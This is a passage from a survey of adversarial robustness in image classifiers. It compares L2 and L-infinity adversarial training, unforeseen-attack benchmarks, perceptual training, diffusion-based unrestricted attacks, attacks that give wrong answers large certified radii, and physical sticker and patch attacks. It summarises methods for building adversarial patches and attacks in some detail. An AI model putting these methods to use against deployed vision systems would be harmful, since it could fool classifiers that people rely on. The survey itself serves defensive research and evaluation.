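| L-infinity | 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
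| L-infinity | 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity | 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

The best L2-trained model has a mean score of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training and 42.3 for the best L-infinity-trained model. L2 training lowers its clean accuracy by 9.9 points. Kang and colleagues found substantial improvement over the undefended model on every attack except fog. The mean is still only about half of parity, whereas attack-specific models score above 80 on their own attacks, and often above 90.

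The choice between L2 and L-infinity training makes little difference at small budgets. At 4/255, the L-infinity model has 83.9% clean accuracy and an mUAR of 42.3, and linear interpolation between the neighbouring L2 models gives the same mUAR at that accuracy. The L-infinity models at 1/255 and 2/255 also match or slightly exceed the interpolated L2 scores. L2 training does better only at lower clean accuracy. At 79.8% clean accuracy, the L-infinity model has an mUAR of 42.2, compared with an interpolated L2 score of about 48.6.

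Training on both norms at once hardly helps. The best jointly trained model took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

### Why a larger L-infinity budget lowers the score

As the budget increases from 4/255 to 16/255, the L-infinity score rises from 72.1 to 89.1, but mUAR falls from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested these models only with L-infinity attacks would conclude that the larger budget had made them more robust. Kang and colleagues interpret the fall in mUAR as a kind of overfitting to L-infinity distortions that makes the network less robust to other distortions.

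Lower clean accuracy can't be the main reason, because the L2 model at 18.8 has lower clean accuracy than the L-infinity model at 32/255 (68.3% against 70.8%), but its mUAR is nearly 19 points higher.

The shape of the L-infinity ball suggests a more specific explanation. A network that has to tolerate a shift of 32/255 in every colour value at once must rely on strong contrasts instead of faint ones. An attacker who can concentrate the change in a few pixels may then erase those contrasts. L-infinity training never includes such an attack, because it limits each value's change to about an eighth of its range. The drop in UAR(L2) from 73.6 to 41.9 and the conflict between L-infinity and L1 robustness in Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem both fit this explanation, but the ImageNet-UA experiments do not test it directly.

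### Why L2 robustness fails against large warps

Kang and colleagues also attacked a model trained with an L2 budget of 9,600, or 37.6 on the 0 to 1 scale. It appeared to resist small elastic warps well, but the resistance disappeared with large ones. Because of this result, they warn against testing at a single distortion size. They do not give a cause.

Part of the cause is probably that even a small warp can take an image outside the L2 ball. Suppose a 224 by 224 photograph contains twenty vertical edges, each running the full height with a contrast of 0.2. The table gives the L2 norm of the change to the image when all of them move sideways.

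| Displacement | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| 0.25 pixels | 5.8 |
| 1 pixel | 23 |
| 8 pixels | 66 |

The first two changes would fit inside the training budget of 37.6, and the third would not.

Training with a larger L2 budget would not solve the problem, because networks can learn to resist large warps but not L2 perturbations of the same length. The best L2-trained model has only 19.9% accuracy under L2 attacks at a budget of 18.8, while elastic-trained models have 57.0% accuracy under warps of up to eight pixels.

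The elastic scores may also overstate robustness. In their earlier study of transfer, Kang and colleagues used 30 training steps for elastic attacks instead of the usual 10, and were still not confident that the search had found the worst warps.

### Does the L2 advantage survive a broader test?

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The new version has nineteen attacks outside the usual pixel norms, eight of which form the main test. Four of these eight are new overlays or corruptions: wood-grain rings, coloured polygons (kaleidoscope), coarse blocks (pixel) and horizontal bars with shifted colours (glitch). The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. UA2 is not comparable with mUAR because it does not divide by attack-specific accuracy and it counts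 any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, L2 training still gives a higher UA2. A ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 scores 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1.6% for no defence. Different random starts for the attacks change these averages by only about 0.1 points. The advantage again depends on the budget. With an L2 budget of 1 and an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the two models have the same clean accuracy (69.1%) and UA2 (6.4%).

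The results for the individual attacks make the L2 advantage look much narrower:

| Attack | Undefended | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

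Without the JPEG attack, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%, so JPEG accounts for the whole advantage of L2 training in this pair of models.

JPEG is also the attack where an L2 advantage is least surprising. Apart from colour conversion and rounding, JPEG rewrites each small patch of the image as a sum of waves, and with suitable scaling this leaves L2 length unchanged. An L2 ball in pixel space is therefore roughly an L2 ball in JPEG space. The same is not true of an L-infinity ball, because small changes to many waves can add up to a large change in one pixel.

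The L2 advantage is also less consistent on CIFAR-10. A network trained with an L2 budget of 1 has a UA2 of 45.8%, compared with 41.5% for one trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. When both types of network train on a much larger set of generated images, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, they score 51.2% and 51.5%. In a third comparison, an L2 model with a stated budget of 2 scores only 21.4%, compared with 39.8% for an L-infinity model. The L2 model's clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as an undefended network's 95.8%. That is implausibly high for a network trained at four times the usual budget, so its training was probably much weaker than stated.

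People do far better than any of these networks. In a multiple-choice test on 200 ImageNet classes, a majority vote of four raters was right on about 91% of the attacked images and 95% of the clean ones. The raters had an easier task than the classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, but the attacks leave most objects recognisable.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran unoptimised versions of the attacks, with random settings. The L2-trained ResNet-50 classifies 43.2% of these images correctly, and the undefended one 55.2%. Most of this gap probably reflects the L2 model's lower accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against 76.1%. The L2 model also does worse on a standard set of random corruptions such as blur and noise. A developer who expects ordinary bad weather and no attacker would therefore be better off with the undefended model.

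### Rotations and translations

A rotation combined with a shift has only three settings: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width and height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal distances and 5 vertical distances, and counted an image as correctly classified only if the network got it right under every one.

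The tests covered only networks trained with L-infinity attacks in the style of Madry and colleagues, not L2-trained networks. Each entry below is a percentage of test images.

| Data | Training | Clean | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
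| Handwritten digits | L-infinity | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is about three points, similar to what Tramèr and Boneh found. On handwritten digits, L-infinity training makes the network far more vulnerable to shifts but not to rotations. Under shifts alone, accuracy falls from 89.8% with ordinary training to 34.1% with L-infinity training, while under rotations alone it rises slightly, from 71.0% to 72.0%.

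Training on the transformations themselves works much better. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 this raised worst-case accuracy to 69.2%, and to 71.2% with a slightly wider range of transformations. Classifying several randomly transformed copies and taking a majority vote raised it to about 82%.

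These experiments also show that gradient attacks, which many other tests of spatial robustness rely on, can miss the most damaging distortions. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD on the three settings left accuracy at 62.7%, but trying all 775 combinations cut it to 2.8%. Ten random guesses cut it to 20.1%. The loss has many separate peaks as the image turns or shifts, and PGD gets stuck on low ones. An elastic warp has too many settings to search exhaustively, so the published accuracies against it all depend on gradient methods. If elastic attacks get stuck in the same way, those accuracies are too high.

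### Training against a perceptual distance

L2 distance is a poor predictor of whether people notice a change to an image. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people two images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack. LPIPS, the network-based distance introduced earlier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. L2 distance predicted this less well than even LPIPS computed from an untrained network.

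LPIPS passes both images through a network, scales the activations at each layer and position to a standard length, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The distance d(x, x′) is an L2 norm computed on features φ instead of pixels. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the usual min-max objective with the constraint d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting onto this constraint set is difficult, so the inner loop maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding ε, λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε). In one version, φ comes from the network being trained.

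Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with norm-based training on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. They set the strength of each test attack so that people noticed each kind about equally often. "Any" is the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
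| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| The attack itself | varies | 55.7 | 41.0 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 69.3 | not applicable |

L2 training transfers well to L-infinity and JPEG attacks, reaching more than three-quarters of the accuracy of models trained against the attack being tested. It reaches only about a third against warping and less than half against recolouring. The gap between L2 and L-infinity training is again widest on JPEG attacks, but L2 training also beats L-infinity training by 18 points against warping, which it did not do in the 2023 benchmark.

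PAT does slightly worse than L2 training on the first three attacks and much better on warping and recolouring. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacked images and found that equally noticeable attacks produce images at similar LPIPS distances from the originals but at widely different L2 distances, so no workable L2 budget covers them all. Dai and colleagues' objection that PAT's training attack overlaps with the test attacks applies here too.

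The paper's summary figure overstates PAT's lead. It gives average accuracy on unseen attacks as 31.5% for L2 training and 46.4% for PAT. The 31.5% matches the published results only if it includes the paper's strongest perceptual attack, which reduces accuracy to 0.5% for the L2 model and 2.4% for PAT. PAT's average excludes this attack because PAT was trained on a version of it. On the four attacks that neither model was trained on, the averages are 39.2% and 48.6%, so the lead is about 9 points instead of 15.

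Kaufmann and colleagues found an even smaller benefit when they tested PAT on their eight attacks. On the 100-class subset, PAT has a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for an L2-trained model with a budget of 18.8, although elsewhere the paper gives 22.6% for the best norm-trained model. PAT also has higher clean accuracy than this L2 model, 75.0% against 71.6%. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation regulariser raises PAT's UA2 to 29.5%. Many of the newer distortions, such as polygons and wood grain, are plainly visible, so they probably fall outside the set of subtle changes that PAT trains on.

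### Do higher norm scores predict resistance to other attacks?

Correlations calculated from the twelve norm-trained models in the ImageNet-UA table are 0.96 between mUAR and UAR(L2) and 0.59 between mUAR and UAR(L-infinity). The L2 score is the better predictor even among the six models trained on L-infinity attacks, where its correlation with mUAR is 0.91, compared with 0.34 for the L-infinity score. If a developer can run only one norm-based test, L2 is therefore the better choice, whichever norm the model was trained on.

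These correlations probably overstate how well an L2 score would predict robustness to unforeseen attacks in other settings. The twelve models share one architecture and one dataset, and differ only in the norm and perturbation budget used in training. Two of the six attacks in mUAR, L1 and JPEG, are also closely related to norm-bounded attacks.

The relationship is weaker across more varied models. Kaufmann and colleagues report that norm robustness correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained networks, but that several networks with no adversarial training also score well on it. Across the ten ImageNet models in their main table, which were chosen as strong performers or baselines, accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 4/255 has a correlation of only 0.44 with UA2.

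Architecture and pretraining account for much of the difference between models. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern undefended network pretrained on a larger image collection, has 0.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, but its UA2 is 19.2%, compared with 13.9% for the L2-trained ResNet-50. Under elastic warping, its accuracy is 39.1%, compared with 11.9% for the L2 model. Architecture and pretraining can also work together with adversarial training. A vision transformer trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 has a UA2 of 25.8%.

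DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, has the highest UA2, 27.7%, but that score may be inflated. Its accuracy under the L-infinity PGD attack at 4/255 was 15.3%, but it fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The same switch reduced the accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight attacks used to calculate UA2 all rely on PGD, so a stronger search method might also lower DINOv2's UA2.

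## Does L2 robustness help against semantic and unrestricted image changes?

Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 training helps somewhat against recolouring within set limits, but there is little evidence that it protects reliably without them. An unrestricted attacker can repaint whole regions, change the lighting or a person's apparent age, or use a generative model to create a new image. Most experiments with generative attacks target undefended or L-infinity-trained networks, so the evidence on L2 comes mainly from smoothed classifiers and handwritten digits.

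### Judging an attack without a norm

Researchers who test norm-bounded attacks assume that a small change leaves the true label intact, so they can count every change in the model's output as a success. Without a norm, they have to check the label some other way. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, start from an image x that the model labels correctly and set three conditions for an altered version x′:

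- People most often give x′ the same label as x.
- The model gives x′ a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified the images look differs between altered and real images by no more than a set tolerance.

An attacker who only needs to get past an automatic filter can ignore the third condition.

Images generated from scratch have no original to compare with. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, count such an image as adversarial if the generator was asked for one class and the classifier outputs another. But an attack can make the generator produce the wrong object. If a request for a frog produces a lizard and the classifier outputs "lizard", the classifier is right, yet the attack success rate goes up. Dai, Liang and Xiao warn that the success rate alone does not show when this has happened.

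Vague class boundaries cause a similar problem. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) generates attacks from a written description and uses a taxonomy of labels to decide which wrong answers should count. A picture of a husky might pass for a malamute, so the output "malamute" is much weaker evidence of an error than "teapot".

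Asking people is better, but they can be careless or answer a question other than the one that matters. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people, each of whom scored 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). In the first of their six studies, they invited 128 people who had reported normal colour vision. Seventeen failed a colour-vision test, some probably through inattention, 16 failed a comprehension check and 5 failed attention checks. Random answers from such people would have made attacked and real images look more alike than they were. Even the careful raters judged only whether an image looked modified, so their answers don't confirm that its original label was still correct.

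*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) asked six people to name the object in photographs covered with geometric masks. They averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply even on the easiest masks. An adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 held up much better, but it is only one network. The human test was also lenient, because participants chose among only ten classes.

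### How a generative attack searches

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Many such models work in a latent space, where a short code represents the image and a decoder turns the code into pixels. The attacker looks for a code that decodes to an image the classifier labels differently than people do.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe this search as sampling from a product of two distributions:

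p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The victim distribution, p_vic, is high where the classifier favours a chosen wrong label. The distance distribution, p_dis, is high for images that resemble the original, x₀. If p_dis(x) ∝ exp(−c‖x − x₀‖₂²), a bell curve centred on the original, the attack is an ordinary one with a penalty on L2 distance. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original image. Large pixel changes then carry little penalty, provided the diffusion model would plausibly generate the changed image.

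At each denoising step, the diffusion model produces a distribution over slightly cleaner images, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The attack shifts the mean to μ + (c/T)Σg, where g is the direction that makes the wrong label more likely, T is the number of steps and c sets the strength. The remaining steps smooth the shifted image into one that looks like a photograph.

Computing g exactly requires the classifier's gradients. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a direction from the classifier's output probabilities, using up to 720 queries per image in its unguided attack. It limits each update of the latent code to an L-infinity norm of 0.1, which does not bound the change in pixels. One variant also searches near the original prompt's numerical encoding for an encoding that makes the wrong label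 more likely.

Adversarial training affects what this search produces. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from p_vic alone for handwritten digits, the digit shapes were clearer with an adversarially trained classifier than with an ordinary one, which gave vague shapes. An attack on an adversarially trained classifier therefore tends to add visible features of the wrong class. These features make the attack easier for people to notice, but they also make it more likely that an image counted as a successful attack has a new true label.

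### Success rates against adversarially trained networks

Fazlija and colleagues ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on a ResNet-50 trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They used 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The ratings are on the scale from −2 to +2.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images |
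|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion, guided by the model's attention maps | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
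| ACA | Diffusion, searches the latent space | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the attacks came within the tolerance of 0.2 rating points. The most successful attack, NCF, looked the least natural, and the least successful, AdvPP, looked the most natural. Success and rating correlate at −0.72 across all six attacks. This is consistent with a robust network forcing attackers to make visible changes, but six attacks are too few to establish it. ACA's 42.8% warrants particular caution because Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

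Measuring how much a defence helps requires an undefended network for comparison. Chen and colleagues attacked eleven standard networks and four adversarially trained ones, three of which share the Inception-v3 architecture with one of the standard networks. Those three date from 2016 and 2017 and were trained on one-step L-infinity attacks with budgets of up to 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under each attack, averaged over these three adversarially trained networks.

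| Attack | Standard Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 34.5 | 41.5 |
| ACA | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| NatADiff | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| APA-SG | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| APA-GC | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| Chen and colleagues' attack, steered towards the runner-up class | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The first five attacks build each image against other networks and then try it on the victim, so their results also depend on which networks the attacker used. Adversarial training gains at most seven points, usually fewer than four. But training on one-step attacks is a weak defence, and in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments it taught networks to recognise the attack itself. Neither study attacked an L2-trained network with a diffusion model, so a modern L2-trained network might gain more than these three did.

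The remaining accuracies may also be too low, because some attacked images may no longer show the original object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards the runner-up class can add features of that class. They judge image quality by FID, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. Fazlija and colleagues tested a closely related measure, and NCF scored best of their six attacks, the opposite of what people thought.

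Some adversarially trained networks resist an unrestricted attack more often than not. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that one such attack, SAE, fooled four of these networks 20% to 39% of the time, well above their error rates of 3% to 9% on clean images. Its claim that existing defences are ineffective against unrestricted attacks, because they mainly address norm-bounded ones, is therefore too strong.

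### Large certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, tested L2 robustness more directly by attacking classifiers that use randomized smoothing. They wanted a wrong label with a large certified radius, so that the altered image would look safer to an operator who relies on certificates. Their method, the Shadow Attack, picks a wrong class and looks for the change δ that minimises

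L + λc·C(δ) + λtv·TV(δ) + λs·Dissim(δ)

L is the classifier's average loss for the wrong class over hundreds of noisy copies of the altered image. When L is low, the classifier gives most copies the same wrong label, which produces a large radius. C penalises the average change in each colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises treating the red, green and blue values differently. Together, these three penalties favour soft patches of light and shade, which can have a large L2 norm without being easy to notice.

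The attack found a misclassified version of every original photograph on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. When it could only lighten or darken pixels, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares average certified radii.

| Data | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
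| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images have larger radii on average than natural ones, but in their table this is not true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet photograph instead of all 999, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Adversarially training the smoothed classifier did not solve the problem on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, attacked images still had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for natural ones.

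The result is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which does not guarantee that the label at the centre of the ball is correct or that the image there is an unmanipulated photograph.

The theorem also sets a minimum size for the attack. Suppose the original x has one label with radius R and x′ has another label with radius R′. If x and x′ were closer than R + R′, some image would lie inside both balls and have two labels, which is impossible. The attacker must therefore move the image by at least R + R′. The CIFAR-10 averages at σ = 0.5 give 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. A change of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, shifts each by about five brightness levels out of 256, which is easy to hide in a smooth shadow.

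A large radius is therefore poor evidence that an input is clean. If an operator used the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 and accepted only images with a radius above 0.2, nearly all attacked images would pass, because their radii average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Most natural images would probably fail, since their average is 0.14. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, a minimum radius would help somewhat, at least against this version of the attack.

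The same weakness appears in a defence that certifies L-infinity budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked gave correct, certified answers on about 29% of natural images and wrong, certified answers on about 33% of attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues report no human labelling, so the only evidence that people would still recognise the attacked images is the examples in the paper.

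### When the true label changes and the answer does not

A network can also be too robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studies invariance attacks, which change an image's true label without changing the model's prediction. If the smallest change that alters the true label has length ε*, a model that predicts one label throughout a ball of radius greater than ε* around the image must be wrong somewhere inside it. Ordinary robust accuracy counts those errors as successes because it compares every prediction with the original label.

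The experiments used 100 test images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each one, an automated attack found a similar training image of another class, rotated and shifted it slightly to align it with the original, and then changed the original to look more like it within a norm limit. The attack limited either the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) or the largest change to any pixel (the L-infinity norm, with limits of 0.3 and 0.4). Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

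The table shows how often people changed their answer. The last three columns give the percentage of those relabelled images on which each network agreed with people. On unaltered digits, all three networks agreed with people 99% of the time.

| Attack | People changed the label | Undefended | Trained with L-infinity, 0.3 | Trained with L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, typically 25 pixels changed | 55% | 80 | 56 | 27 |
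| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51 | 16 | 19 |

The L2-trained network does far worse than the undefended one in every row, but these failures fall outside its L2 ball. Turning 25 pixels from black to white has an L2 norm of 5, well above the training budget of 2. The 0% is the only result for a trained network that falls within that network's training budget. The samples are also small. The middle row is based on only about 21 images, so its 5% represents a single image.

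A network with proven robustness can still keep its original label for an image after a change that leads people to label it differently. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, its outputs matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. People labelled 88% of those differently from the originals, and the network agreed with people on 12%.

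Such networks can score well on ordinary tests because the test images are so uniform. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8 but is fairly predictive of it in MNIST. An L-infinity change of 0.4 does not erase that cue, so a robust network can rely on it.

On photographs, the usual L2 budgets are mostly too small to change what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. Random noise of the same L2 size is invisible. A certified radius of 3 is far below both changes, but the largest budget in Kang and colleagues' main comparison, 18.8, is close.

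Changing a small object takes a much smaller L2 perturbation. Suppose a distant traffic light covers 5 by 5 pixels, and switching it from red to green changes two of the three values in each pixel by 0.4. The L2 norm of this change is √(25 × 2) × 0.4, or about 2.8. A traffic-light classifier with a certified radius of 3 on that image would have to give the same answer for both colours.

### Defences that target the change itself

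A developer who knows which changes to expect can train on them. In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) encode each photograph as a latent code and find directions in the latent space that each alter one attribute, such as lighting, face orientation or hairstyle. They then use adversarial training, limiting the norm of changes to the code instead of the pixels.

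The chosen attributes must be irrelevant to the task. Training a network to ignore apparent age may help it recognise a face, but it would ruin an age estimator. The defence also covers only edits the generator can produce, and poor reconstructions could fit the classifier to the generator's flaws. Wang and colleagues report greater robustness to various real-world distortions, but this is weaker evidence than a test against an attacker with a different generator.

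Randomized smoothing can prove robustness to some transformations. The defender draws a random parameter a from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, applies the transformation T(x, a) instead of adding noise to the pixels, and takes a vote over many draws. If applying two transformations in a row adds their parameters, so that T(T(x, a), b) = T(x, a + b), then an attacker who applies b shifts the bell curve by b. Cohen and colleagues' argument then applies to the parameter, and the winning class cannot change while |b| is below σΦ⁻¹(pA).

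For a uniform change in brightness with σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.23 in every colour value. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the largest such shift has an L2 norm of about 90, which is thirty times the radius of 3 that is already hard to certify with pixel noise.

The certificate covers only uniform brightness changes, so a change to a few pixels falls outside it, however small its L2 norm. Applying a real transformation twice also rarely gives exactly the same result as applying it once by the combined amount. Brightness values are clipped at 0 and 1, and rotating a grid of pixels twice blurs it more than rotating it once. A proof for rotations therefore has to allow for resampling error, for instance by treating it as a small L2 perturbation and adding pixel noise to cover it. L2 certification is useful there because the resampling error is small even when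 the rotation is large.

Training on transformed images also partly reduces excessive invariance. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to L-infinity training on MNIST, the resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

These defences all need a list of harmless changes, and an attacker with a diffusion model can make changes outside that list. A perfect measure of similarity would remove the need for a list, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as classifying the images in the first place. If a measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly by its nearest match.

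## Does L2 robustness help against stickers, patches and other physical attacks?

L2 robustness sometimes helps against physical attacks, but the gains vary too much between tasks to rely on. In simulated tests by Wu and colleagues, randomized smoothing more than doubled a network's accuracy on stop signs with adversarial stickers, but face-recognition networks that used it still had very low accuracy against patterned eyeglass frames. Few tests with printed and photographed attacks have included models trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations, and the clearest one used L-infinity training rather than L2.

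### What changes when an attack has to pass through a camera

A physical attacker usually controls only a small part of the scene but can print almost anything on it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, uses a typical threat model in which the attacker can place one patch of limited size, with any content, in the camera's view but cannot alter the robot's software or instructions. An L2 budget describes this attacker poorly, because paint on a pair of eyeglass frames alone can have an L2 norm of about 30.

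The printed pattern also has to work when photographed. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain that distance, angle, lighting and the camera's processing distort its colours and shape. Faint perturbations spread over a whole image are hard for a camera to capture, so physical attacks tend to be visible.

In 2025, Wang, Chou and colleagues argued in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* that ordinary perturbations lose their effect in the physical world because they act on features that small disturbances destroy. When the researchers added noise to a picture of a black swan, a network's attention moved from the feathers' texture to the neck, head and beak, and it stayed mostly there in photographs taken from various distances and angles.

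This suggests that L2 training may not transfer well to physical attacks, because it mainly makes a network ignore faint patterns. A camera would often fail to capture those patterns anyway, and a physical attacker can use strong ones instead.

### Optimising a patch over many views

Attackers allow for changing conditions by making a patch work on average over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the objective as

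minimise over δ: the average over random transformations A of [ L(x₁ ⊕ Aδ, t) + … + L(x_J ⊕ Aδ, t) ]

Here δ is the patch, x₁ to x_J are photographs, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is the network's loss for that label. A rotates and moves the patch, and ⊕ pastes it over the photograph. The search repeatedly draws a random transformation, computes the loss and adjusts the patch's colours to lower it. A pattern that works at only one angle has a high average loss.

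The patch may still fail under conditions that the simulation left out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, designed patterned clothes by rendering them on a 3D model of a person from different angles. They penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and they shifted the pattern at random because real bodies differ in shape. In simulation, clothes designed without the random shifts lost more of their effect when the pattern was slightly out of place.

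### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

For frames and stickers, Wu and colleagues changed the pixels inside a fixed mask M to maximise the loss L(f(x + Mδ), y), without averaging over views.

The face-recognition network had to distinguish ten people, and it identified 98.9% of 470 unaltered test photographs correctly. The attack then coloured in eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of each photograph, using up to 300 optimisation steps. Wu and colleagues compared several defences:

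- *L-infinity training* with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The 8/255 networks did best, but their accuracy was below 40% under strong attacks and below 70% on unaltered photographs.
- *Curriculum training*, which starts with a small L-infinity budget and doubles it in stages up to 32/255. These networks were generally more accurate on unaltered photographs but much less robust to the frames.
- *Randomized smoothing* with σ between 0.25 and 1. Accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often close to zero under strong ones.

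The stop-sign test used 40 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows the percentage of them classified correctly after different numbers of attack steps, using the best setting for each defence.

| Defence | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Curriculum L-infinity training, up to 16/255 | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 100 | 70 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

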